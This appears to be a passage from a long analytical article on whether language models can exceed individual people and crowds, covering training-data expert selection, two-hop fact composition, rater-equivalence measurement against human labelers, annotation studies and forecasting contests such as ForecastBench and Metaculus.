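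Training could still favor the truth over a popular error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models on 5,000 math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would put 50% of its probability on the correct solution. The largest model in this test put 59.0% there when the wrong solutions contained random errors, but 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions. Training did slightly favor the truth over one false rule of a different design. If larger models and ordinary text behave the same way, training does little to filter out a consistent misconception, and the model will mostly repeat whichever version people wrote more often.

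The model may still pick up signs of who is writing from how a question is worded. The wording is part of the question x, and a cryptographer words a question about encryption differently from a layperson. Cunningham quotes a blogger's remark that ChatGPT gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions. If that is right, expert phrasing could raise the experts' share g for a question even where laypeople write most of the text on the topic.

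Finished models do respond to information about sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that contradicted each other about an invented person, place or product. The models tended to favor government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. But when two social media users each supplied a table with the same claim, every model favored that claim over the government's. The same happened when one user's table appeared twice, but when a single table was attributed to both users, the models still favored the government source. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models more than increasing the number of people who made the claim.

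Stated expertise is also a poor substitute for accuracy. The models in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) followed endorsements in proportion to the endorser's stated expertise, even when the endorsed answer was wrong. A wrong endorsement from a high-level expert also made them more confident in the error. Someone who merely sounds like an authority could presumably have a similar effect.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true, using common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between the two, so more training did not steadily bring them closer to the truth.

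There is little direct evidence that real language models select for experts. The tests with sources and endorsements put the conflict in the prompt, so they show how a trained model treats its sources but not how training weighted millions of writers. None of these studies measured how much of the real text on a topic came from people who knew it, or whether a model trained on that text followed them. Selection is a plausible explanation for why models do well on specialist subjects, but its strength on any particular topic is unknown.

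### Joining facts that nobody held together

Selection needs at least one contributor who knows the answer. Cunningham gives an example, simplified here, in which nobody does. Two people both know that three numbers add up to 10. One of them also knows that the second number is 3, and the other knows that the third is 2. Neither can work out the first number, but someone who reads both people's notes can see that it is 5.

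Abreu and colleagues tested this with *two-hop* questions, which require two facts in sequence. For example, naming the award that a film's screenwriter won requires knowing who wrote the film and what award that person won. Each simulated expert knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The training data contained 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The test questions combined facts from different clusters, so no expert could answer them.

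The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, recalled the single facts almost perfectly but got only 34% of the test questions right. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20%. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in training. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while varying the phrasing of the two-hop examples made no difference.

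Abreu and colleagues explain the role of these worked compositions with an argument about simplicity. A model can memorize every two-hop example separately, which takes one entry per example, or it can store the single facts once and learn a general way to chain them. An entity with three facts leading to it and four leading away from it adds only seven single facts but yields twelve two-hop ones. Chaining becomes the simpler solution once

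number of two-hop examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of chaining

and a learner that prefers simple solutions will then find it. The full training set had 80,000 examples for 54,500 facts, so the condition held unless chaining is very expensive. An accuracy of 34% suggests that real training follows this preference only loosely.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific obstacle in small models trained from scratch on invented facts. A model could use a fact as the second step of a new question only if that fact had been the second step of a training example. Its early layers identified the linking entity correctly, but its later layers had learned to retrieve a further fact about that entity only where training had required it. This would help explain why more worked examples raised accuracy in the experiment by Abreu and colleagues,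 because more examples cover more facts in the second position. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, similarly report that a standard model answered almost no two-hop questions whose linking entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example.

The task is much easier when the model writes out the intermediate step. When Abreu and colleagues had their model name the linking entity before it answered, accuracy rose above 60%. Each half of the problem is then a question whose answer appears in some expert's text, so skill generalization becomes two rounds of expert selection.

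### The same test on real language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained existing models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as who is married to whom and where each spouse was born, then asked for the birthplace of a person's spouse. The models had learned the single facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. They could, however, answer at once if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model taught only that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

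Two facts from different contributors will usually be in different documents, and models failed to combine the invented facts when they were separated that way. But models seem to combine facts from ordinary pretraining more easily, and newer models are much better at it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without any written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the questions that required combining two facts. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of them, and 34% of those that required three. For those scores, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as meaningless filler. Without the filler, Gemini got 46% and 18%. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, because its developer offers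 no way to turn reasoning off.

Greenblatt's models had training besides imitation, which may account for part of the improvement. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), ordinary pretraining alone achieved little. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on very simple two-hop questions whose facts were all in the prompt, where guessing would score 33%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

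Greenblatt's scores show that models can combine facts they learned separately, but not that they reach answers no contributor could, since a well-read person could answer many of the questions. The limits on combining facts silently matter much less for models that write out their reasoning.

### What each mechanism can beat

The mechanisms differ in which groups of contributors they can outperform. In the table, the equal-weight crowd is a vote of everyone who contributed to the training data. The crowd that consults its specialists weights each person's vote on a topic according to their accuracy on that topic.

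| Mechanism | Best individual | Equal-weight crowd | Crowd that consults its specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Yes, if errors differ enough | No, matches it at best | No |
| Expert selection | Yes, if people write more on what they know | Yes, where the informed are outvoted but write more | No, matches it at best |
| Skill generalization | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the specialists answer separately |

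Cunningham similarly distinguishes a model that beats the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person from one that beats the best person on each question. Reducing noise and combining expertise can achieve the first three. Beating the best person on each question takes more, such as joining different people's knowledge or finding patterns in the data that people missed.

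Skill generalization can give a model an advantage even over a panel of specialists who vote separately. If a question needs one fact from law and one from cryptography, a lawyer and a cryptographer can work out the answer by talking to each other, but neither knows it when they vote separately, and adding more of each to the vote does not help.

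## Measuring a model in numbers of human labelers

In the opening example, the website's model was more accurate than five labelers and less accurate than seven. That comparison required knowing everyone's accuracy, but a real site rarely has an answer key. It has a few labels for each comment, some of them contradictory, and has to use these to work out how many labelers the model is equivalent to. Resnick and colleagues designed rater equivalence for this situation.

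### Drawing the power curve

Suppose ten people have labeled every comment in a sample. The method splits them into an *evaluation panel*, which supplies the target labels, and a *benchmark panel*. It then compares how well the model and the benchmark panel match the target labels.

1. Set aside one person's labels as the evaluation panel.
2. Take one of the other nine people as a benchmark panel of one, and score how well that person's labels match the ones set aside.
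3. Repeat this for up to 200 random splits and average the scores.
4. Do the same for benchmark panels of two, three and so on up to nine, combining each panel's labels into one judgment per comment. Plotted against panel size, the average scores form the *power curve*.
5. Score the model against the same set-aside labels, and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

If pc(x) is the height of the curve at panel size x, then

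rater equivalence = min{x : pc(x) ≥ the model's score}

The curve is straight between whole numbers of labelers, so a rater equivalence can be a fraction. A value of 1.96 corresponds to using two labelers on 96% of the items and one on the rest. If even nine labelers together score below the model, the data show only that its rater equivalence is at least nine.

If errors are independent, one person's labels can serve as the target for this comparison, even though on the website they are wrong 30% of the time. The errors in the labels lower the scores of the model and the panels but don't change their order. A judge with accuracy a matches such a labeler on a share 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a of the comments, so the model scores 64.0%, a panel of five 63.5% and a panel of seven 65.0%. A panel of six that settles ties by coin flip does as well as a panel of five. The curve reaches the model's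 score at about 6.4 labelers, as it would with an answer key.

A model and human labelers must be scored against the same target. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing a model's agreement with a majority vote to one labeler's agreement with another. On the website, the model would match the majority of nine labelers 78% of the time, while two labelers match each other 58% of the time. Much of that gap comes from using the majority as the target, because a single labeler would match the same majority 66% of the time.

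### Why a poor combining rule flatters the model

The height of the power curve depends on the rule used to combine the benchmark panel's labels into a judgment. If the rule wastes information, the human panels score lower, and it takes more people to match the model.

The problem is worst when judgments are probabilities and the score is cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A simple rule called the frequency combiner sets each label's probability to the share of the panel that chose it. With a panel of one, it assigns a probability of 1 to that person's label, so it can score worse than random guessing even though the label contains useful information.

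Resnick and colleagues replace it with the *Anonymous Bayesian Combiner*, which uses the other items in the dataset to learn what a set of labels predicts about the next one. Suppose two people call a comment an attack and one does not. The combiner calculates how often the next label was "attack" on other comments after two such votes and one against. If that happened 90% of the time, it predicts a 90% chance of "attack". With no labels at all, it predicts the overall frequency of attacks. Resnick and colleagues prove that, given enough items, no other rule for combining anonymous labels has a better expected score under cross-entropy. The combiner therefore gives the model the lowest rater equivalence, which makes the comparison fairest to the human labelers.

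Their study of votes on Reddit, a discussion site, shows how much the choice of combiner can change the result. Researchers had shown people pairs of images from the site and asked which they preferred. Resnick and colleagues treated Reddit's own votes as a classifier that picks the image with the higher net score. The votes were equivalent to 11.41 labelers with the frequency combiner but 2.39 with the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, although most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

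Even the better method of combining labels doesn't account for who gave each one. A method that estimates how reliable each labeler is, such as the Dawid–Skene model, might raise the human panels' scores and further lower the number of labelers the AI model is equivalent to.

### Two older classifiers

The other two case studies also involve systems that predate current language models, so they illustrate the method but provide little evidence about today's AI. In the first, 10 to 20 people had labeled each of 23,179 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. A classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, estimated the probability that each comment was an attack. The classifier was equivalent to 4.24 labelers before *calibration*, which adjusts the probabilities to match how often people labeled comments as attacks, and 7.63 after it.

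Calibration barely changed how well the classifier ranked comments from mild to severe. It mainly made the probabilities more reliable, and that alone raised the rater equivalence by more than three labelers. The 7.63 figure is also imprecise, because the power curve is nearly flat there and a small change in score changes the equivalence a lot. The classifier's developers had placed it between three and five people, using the majority of ten labels as the target and a different sample of comments. A rater equivalence therefore needs to be reported with its scoring rule, combiner and sample.

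In the second study, 30 people rated the credibility of each of 1,377 news events, and a classifier tried to predict from the language of related tweets how many would call the event "certainly accurate". Its rater equivalence was 0.48, meaning it did as well as a process that asked one person about 48% of the events and guessed the average for the rest. Even one person's answer was weak evidence. People chose "certainly accurate" 79.7% of the time, and knowing that one person had chosen it raised the chance that the next person would agree to only 81.4%.

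Researchers have since applied the measure to newer models. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), for example, reports a rater equivalence of about two for a GPT-5 judge.

### A test for replacing one labeler

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask the narrower question of whether a model is a good enough substitute for another person when a researcher needs more labels. Their test needs at least three labelers and usually 50 to 100 items.

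The method leaves out one labeler at a time and compares that person with the model on every item. Whichever matches more of the remaining labelers wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose Ana and Ben call a comment toxic, Carla does not, and the model calls it toxic. With Carla left out, the model matches both remaining labelers and Carla matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, she and the model each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

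Let ρᶠ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρʰ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

after a correction for running several such tests at once. The discount ε reflects the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the labelers are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. A model that beats at least half the labelers passes.

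On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, passed with some way of prompting it. But whether a model passed depended heavily on the choice of ε. In a closer look at four of the models, almost none passed when ε was below 0.05, and almost all did when it was above 0.3.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

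Both tests concern the lower edge of the intermediate regime, where a model becomes as useful as one more labeler. They cannot show that a model is more accurate than the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that when their test counts exact matches, the best possible judge always gives the majority answer. On a yes-or-no item that most labelers get wrong, a model with the right answer can at best tie with the labelers, and it loses to those in the majority if they lead by more than one vote.

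A model can pass the test without much skill. In a dataset of article summaries, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the article. A small Mistral model also gave most summaries the top score, which produced many ties. It passed on this question although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts' scores, while GPT-4o failed with a correlation of 0.62. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

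### Why labels cannot rank a model near the panel

Resnick and colleagues give an example of how agreement with reference labels can mislead. In their example, the reference labels for 1,000 yes-or-no items are right on 900 of them. A perfect model differs from the reference on the 100 wrong labels and scores 90%. A second model repeats all 100 wrong labels and makes 100 mistakes of its own on other items. It also matches the reference on 900 items and scores 90%, but it is right on only 800.

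More generally, for yes-or-no items,

model's accuracy = agreement + (1 − q) − 2s

where q is the accuracy of the reference and s is the share of items on which the model and the reference are both wrong. In the example this comes to 100% − 2s, and s can be anything from 0 to 10%. Without the right answers, nobody can observe s.

If the reference labels are 90% correct, a model that agrees with them on less than 80% of items must be less accurate than they are. Between 80% and 100%, the model could be more or less accurate, and at 100% it is equally accurate, because it makes the same mistakes. No level of agreement can therefore prove that the model is more accurate than the reference.

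Some statistical corrections avoid this problem by assuming that the model's errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors. Resnick and colleagues consider that assumption generally unsafe. It is especially doubtful for a model that learned by imitating people, because the model also learns mistakes that many of them share.

Rater equivalence has the same weakness. In the first section's example of misleading comments, labelers were right 80% of the time on four fifths of the comments and 30% of the time on the rest. The table shows how several judges would score if the target were one more labeler's answer and the 85% model's errors were unrelated to the labelers' errors.

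| Judge | Right answers | Matches with one further labeler |
|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 70% | 66% |
| Majority of three | 76% | 71% |
| Majority of nine | 80% | 76% |
| The 85% model | 85% | 64% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 70% |

The 85% model scores below a single labeler, even though no crowd of these labelers, of any size, is more than 81% accurate. A perfect model has a rater equivalence of only about 2.8. Panels score well because they predict the popular mistakes, which the labeler they are scored against usually makes too. Scoring against a larger panel makes this worse. Against the majority of an unlimited crowd, nine labelers would score 96% and the perfect model 80%.

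Larger evaluation panels can also rank two models in the wrong order. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which one model is right 74% of the time and another 64%. The better model scores higher by less than 0.1 percentage points when both are scored against single labelers, but the worse one scores higher by about 0.2 points when they are scored against the majority vote of three labelers. Without the right answers, nobody could tell which ranking to trust.

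A more limited conclusion is sometimes possible. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show how to establish that a model is better than the average labeler. The argument has two parts:

- If labelers are equally accurate and their successes are independent or positively correlated, two of them are both right on at least p² of the items, where p is their accuracy. So p is at most the square root of their rate of agreement. (For unequal labelers, Xu and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit.)
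- If the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake on the items that the reference gets wrong, then its accuracy is at least its agreement with the reference.

On the original website, two labelers agree 58% of the time, so their accuracy is at most 76%. The model agrees with the majority of nine labelers 78% of the time, so it must be better than the average labeler. With the misleading comments, the same two figures are 81% and 71%, so the method can't show that the model is better than the average labeler, even though it is much better. The second model in the 90% example breaks the assumption about shared mistakes, so the method would give it an accuracy of at least 90%, when its actual accuracy is 80%.

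Xu and colleagues concluded that several models were probably better than the average labeler at judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Such models would be above the lower edge of the intermediate regime. The argument doesn't show whether they are also above the upper edge, the accuracy of the panel's majority, because it sets no limit on that accuracy.

The remedy is to find out the truth for at least a sample of items. A biopsy can establish what a scan showed, and an investigation can establish whether a payment was fraudulent. Evaluators can then score both the model and the panel against these verified answers, and the power curve again measures accuracy.

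### What makes a label right

On some tasks, such as judging whether a joke is funny, there is no truth beyond what people think. If the website wants to know which comments its members find offensive, then the "wrong" answer that 70% of people gave on a misleading comment was the right one. In that case, the "perfect" model in the table was wrong about those comments, and three labelers really were better.

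For such tasks, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a model against one person at a time and averaging the scores, because a majority vote hides how divided people are. In one of their examples, 35% of the items each get a yes from 90% of people, and the other items each get a yes from 30%. A classifier that always says yes agrees with a random person 51% of the time, and one that always says no agrees 49% of the time. If they are scored against the majority vote of three people instead, the classifier that always says no does better, agreeing 52% of the time compared with 48% for the other.

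Resnick and colleagues also recommend this method for some tasks with a right answer, when errors on obvious cases do more harm than errors on borderline ones. A hospital, for example, may face more blame for missing a tumor that nearly every radiologist would have seen. Human labels are a poor guide only if the task has a right answer, nobody can check it, and all errors matter equally. Resnick and colleagues think this combination is uncommon. It may be more common in the oversight of AI, where people often have to judge an answer long before anyone can check it.

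Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the roles of labels further. Under *extension*, labelers stand in for a system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. Under *evidence*, their labels help establish something independent of them, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, the labelers decide the matter, somewhat as a small legislature would. The role determines what it means for a model to be better than a labeler.

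| Role of the labels | What makes a label right | Can a model be more correct than one labeler? | Can it be more correct than the crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own judgment | Yes | Yes, if it predicts the designers better |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views in the community | Yes | More than a sample, but not more than the whole community |
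| Authority | The group's decision | Yes, at predicting the decision | No |

Coyne's example of a factual question is whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine. Whether a word from a popular song is offensive depends on the community's views. A chatbot's tone can be up to its designers. Authority suits politically contested choices, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the chatbot answers.

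The third row covers tasks like the one in the study by Amin and colleagues, where the standard was women's average rating. On such tasks the intermediate regime has a fixed upper limit, but if overseers can afford only five labelers, a model may still outperform every panel they can assemble.

Authority is a stricter limit, because training a model to predict a panel's decisions more accurately would not give it grounds to overrule the panel. A pollster may forecast an election better than any voter could, but if the forecast and the count differ, the forecast is wrong. Likewise, even if a model predicted a panel's decisions almost perfectly, the panel's decision would stand wherever the two differed.

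Few labelers have this kind of authority. Coyne argues that it requires a random or representative group and designers who agree to be bound by the result. When hiring contractors to label data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers preferred applicants who agreed with their own labels, and they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. That is extension, so a model could be more correct than all the contractors by predicting the researchers' judgments better. Coyne also warns that a company might choose labelers who agree with its staff, present their labels as the public's decision, and so appear to shift responsibility for the system's behavior onto the labelers.

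Many labeling tasks mix these roles. The InstructGPT instructions asked contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne notes that a contractor could read this as a question about company policy, the facts or community standards. Even helpfulness combines correctness, which can be a matter of fact, with length and tone, which are not. A single rater equivalence for such labels averages over questions where a model could be more correct than the crowd and questions where it could not.

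## Where models stand: annotation and forecasting

Few studies measure individuals, crowds and models on the same scale. Most that do are about text annotation or forecasting, and how models compare with people differs a lot between the two.

### One guess against several ratings

The study by Amin and colleagues, described in the first section, compared models with both single people and small groups. People and language models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. A separate set of crowd workers, at least 50 from the relevant group for each comment, reported whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did counted as the correct answer. Neither the people making the estimates nor the models saw any of these ratings.

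For all three groups, a single guess from a GPT model had a smaller squared error than a single human guess. People tended to guess too low, while some models guessed too high. The models' bias was smaller, and their variance was much smaller because a model gives nearly the same percentage every time, while two people often give different ones.

For women, one model estimate was as accurate as the average of three to five of their own ratings (see the first section). Suppose 40% of women find a certain comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's "yes" is off by 60 percentage points and a "no" is off by 40. The mean squared error of a single rating is therefore 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, and the average of k women's ratings has an error of 0.24/k. A model matches the average of three women if it is typically off by 28 points, and of five women if it is off by 22. It doesn't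 have to be very precise to do this, because a single yes or no is weak evidence about a group.

Women who report their own views introduce no bias, so each additional rating brings their average closer to the truth. Asking the same model again helps very little, because it repeats its bias. Combining similar-sized models from different developers reduced the error modestly, but the combinations were often still worse than the best single model. Amin and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training cut the variance about tenfold but generally increased the bias.

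The result depends on the model and the prompt. Human guessers did better than some models and worse than others, and larger models were not always more accurate. Adding definitions and examples to the prompt could shift a model from tending to guess too low to tending to guess too high.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help either, and it sometimes made the estimates much worse. Amin and colleagues compared four pairs of models on non-binary people's judgments, with reasoning off and on, and found that reasoning made the estimates less accurate. This may be because the models' written reasoning drifted from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

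Human guessers still did significantly better than most of the models at estimating how non-binary people's judgments of a comment differ from men's. A model can therefore be good at estimating how toxic a comment seems in general and still miss comments that trouble a particular minority. In a second dataset, the only model tested made larger errors as groups became more specific, and generally made larger errors for less common groups. That dataset had no human guesses, so it doesn't show whether people would do better.

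### A model against twenty workers

On tasks with a right answer, a model can outperform the crowd as a whole, as GPT-4 did in 2023. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) responded to earlier claims that GPT-4 labels text better than crowd workers. Many of the studies behind those claims had compared GPT-4 with individual workers, and some had used data it might have seen in training.

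He and colleagues instead managed their crowd carefully, requiring workers to pass a qualification test and removing poor performers between batches. The 415 workers sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. The abstracts were all from 2022 or later, to keep them out of GPT-4's training data. Workers gave each segment 20 labels through each of two interfaces, and the researchers used eight algorithms to combine the labels into final answers.

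The best version of this pipeline was right on 81.5% of the segments and GPT-4 on 83.6%, so GPT-4 was already above the intermediate regime relative to this crowd. Twenty labels average out most individual mistakes, so many workers probably shared the remaining errors, and a larger crowd wouldn't have helped much.

The crowd's labels were still useful. He and colleagues used eight algorithms to combine them with GPT-4's labels. Two of the algorithms did better than GPT-4 alone, and the best reached 87.5%. GPT-4 was better than the workers at four of the five categories, but the workers were better at recognizing findings.

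Newer models have still not passed the crowd on some tasks. The previous section gives two examples, the AltRA-Test results and the GPT-5 judge. However, both studies scored the models against other people's labels, which can make an accurate model look worse than it is.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting avoids this problem because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

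A crowd's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records of prediction, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that recent studies use "superforecaster-level" to mean the combined accuracy of several experts. A model that reaches this level has matched a crowd, which is more than matching a typical expert.

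Whether a model beats the crowd also depends on how the crowd's forecasts are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the general public's Brier score as 0.1450 with the median and 0.1586 with the mean, so a model that scored 0.15 would beat the public's mean forecast but not its median. For superforecasters, the median and mean scored about the same (0.1110 and 0.1123). *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that a valid comparison needs both the public and superforecasters.

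*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier tournament in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. The tournament had only 31 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

### The superforecaster median

ForecastBench is a much larger test, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half of the questions, such as whether an inflation measure will have risen by a certain date, come from data series. The other half, called *market questions*, come from prediction platforms. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Members of the public and superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024.

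At first, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it had fallen to 22nd by autumn 2025. The best model they listed, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). They extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

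The gap closed somewhat earlier than that central estimate. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several systems. The leading one, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

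For Cassi's system, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high don't establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that accuracy is equal. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

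These systems also combine several models. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its 2025 results, a reader objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd, and asked how the best model compared with the best individual. The objection applies less to the top systems of 2026, because they also combine several forecasts, but the question about the best individual remained open.

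### How strong the human crowd was

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the finding later in July. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections can be checked independently. The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals.

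The human crowd may also have been small on any one question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* reports that each participant answered 20 of the 200 questions. On those figures, each question received about four superforecasts on average, and their median is easier to match than the median of all 39 would be.

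The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-time round would only postpone the same problem. It proposed a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

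Good Judgment also objected to the questions. The institute values market questions because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, but Good Judgment pointed to examples that a sports or climate database could settle, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

### When forecasters see the market price

On market questions, many AI systems also see the platform's current price or forecast, which combines the judgments of a crowd. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the model's forecasts and the prices in its prompts, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment argued that nobody had checked whether the leading systems of 2026 were doing something similar.

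Dominus, a pseudonymous author, found that the superforecasters had also seen the market price on all 90 of their market questions, so the useful comparison is how much each forecaster improved on that price. The table shows scores on ForecastBench's index for market questions in August 2026. Higher is better, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. The price shown to forecasters is about ten days old by the time they answer.

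| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than someone who always answers 50% when they weren't given the market price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to being significantly more accurate, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled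 them out before the analysis.

The market also allows an indirect comparison between the superforecasters and the AI entries Dominus analyzed. The superforecasters' score comes from 57 questions in 2024, and none of those AI entries answered them. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's was 0.022 better (0.006 to 0.040). The two intervals overlap almost completely.

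The published index makes the change during 2026 hard to see. Between April and August, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, while the top AI score rose only from 75.8 to 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the benchmark rescales its scores as the pool of questions changes, and the pool had become harder. Undoing the rescaling with Dominus's figures leaves the superforecasters' score unchanged and moves the top AI score from about level with the market to 0.022 better.

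Cassi's result is meaningful even with copying, because a system that reads a crowd's forecast and corrects it is more accurate than that crowd. But the result is weak evidence about questions that no crowd has forecast.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates only eight times a year, so this evidence covers few cases.

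### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as AI bots. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, but the bots can't see them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, in early 2026 ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the choice.

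Each team's forecast is the median of its members' for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones. The score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pro team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
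| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) published the last figure in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1, 2026. A score of −0.26 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome an 80% probability, the bots gave it about 79.8%. The p-value is 0.935, so the data give no reason to think that either team was better.

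These results don't rule out a modest difference, though. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In the same example, the bots' true performance could have been equivalent to anything from 76% to 82%. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

In the spring contest, nine of the ten individual Pros ranked above every bot. In summer only four did, and the other six ranked below at least one bot. Metaculus warns that such rankings are noisy, and with 274 bots in the summer contest, the top one was probably lucky as well as good. A less noisy figure comes from spring, when the bot that had done best on the other questions scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

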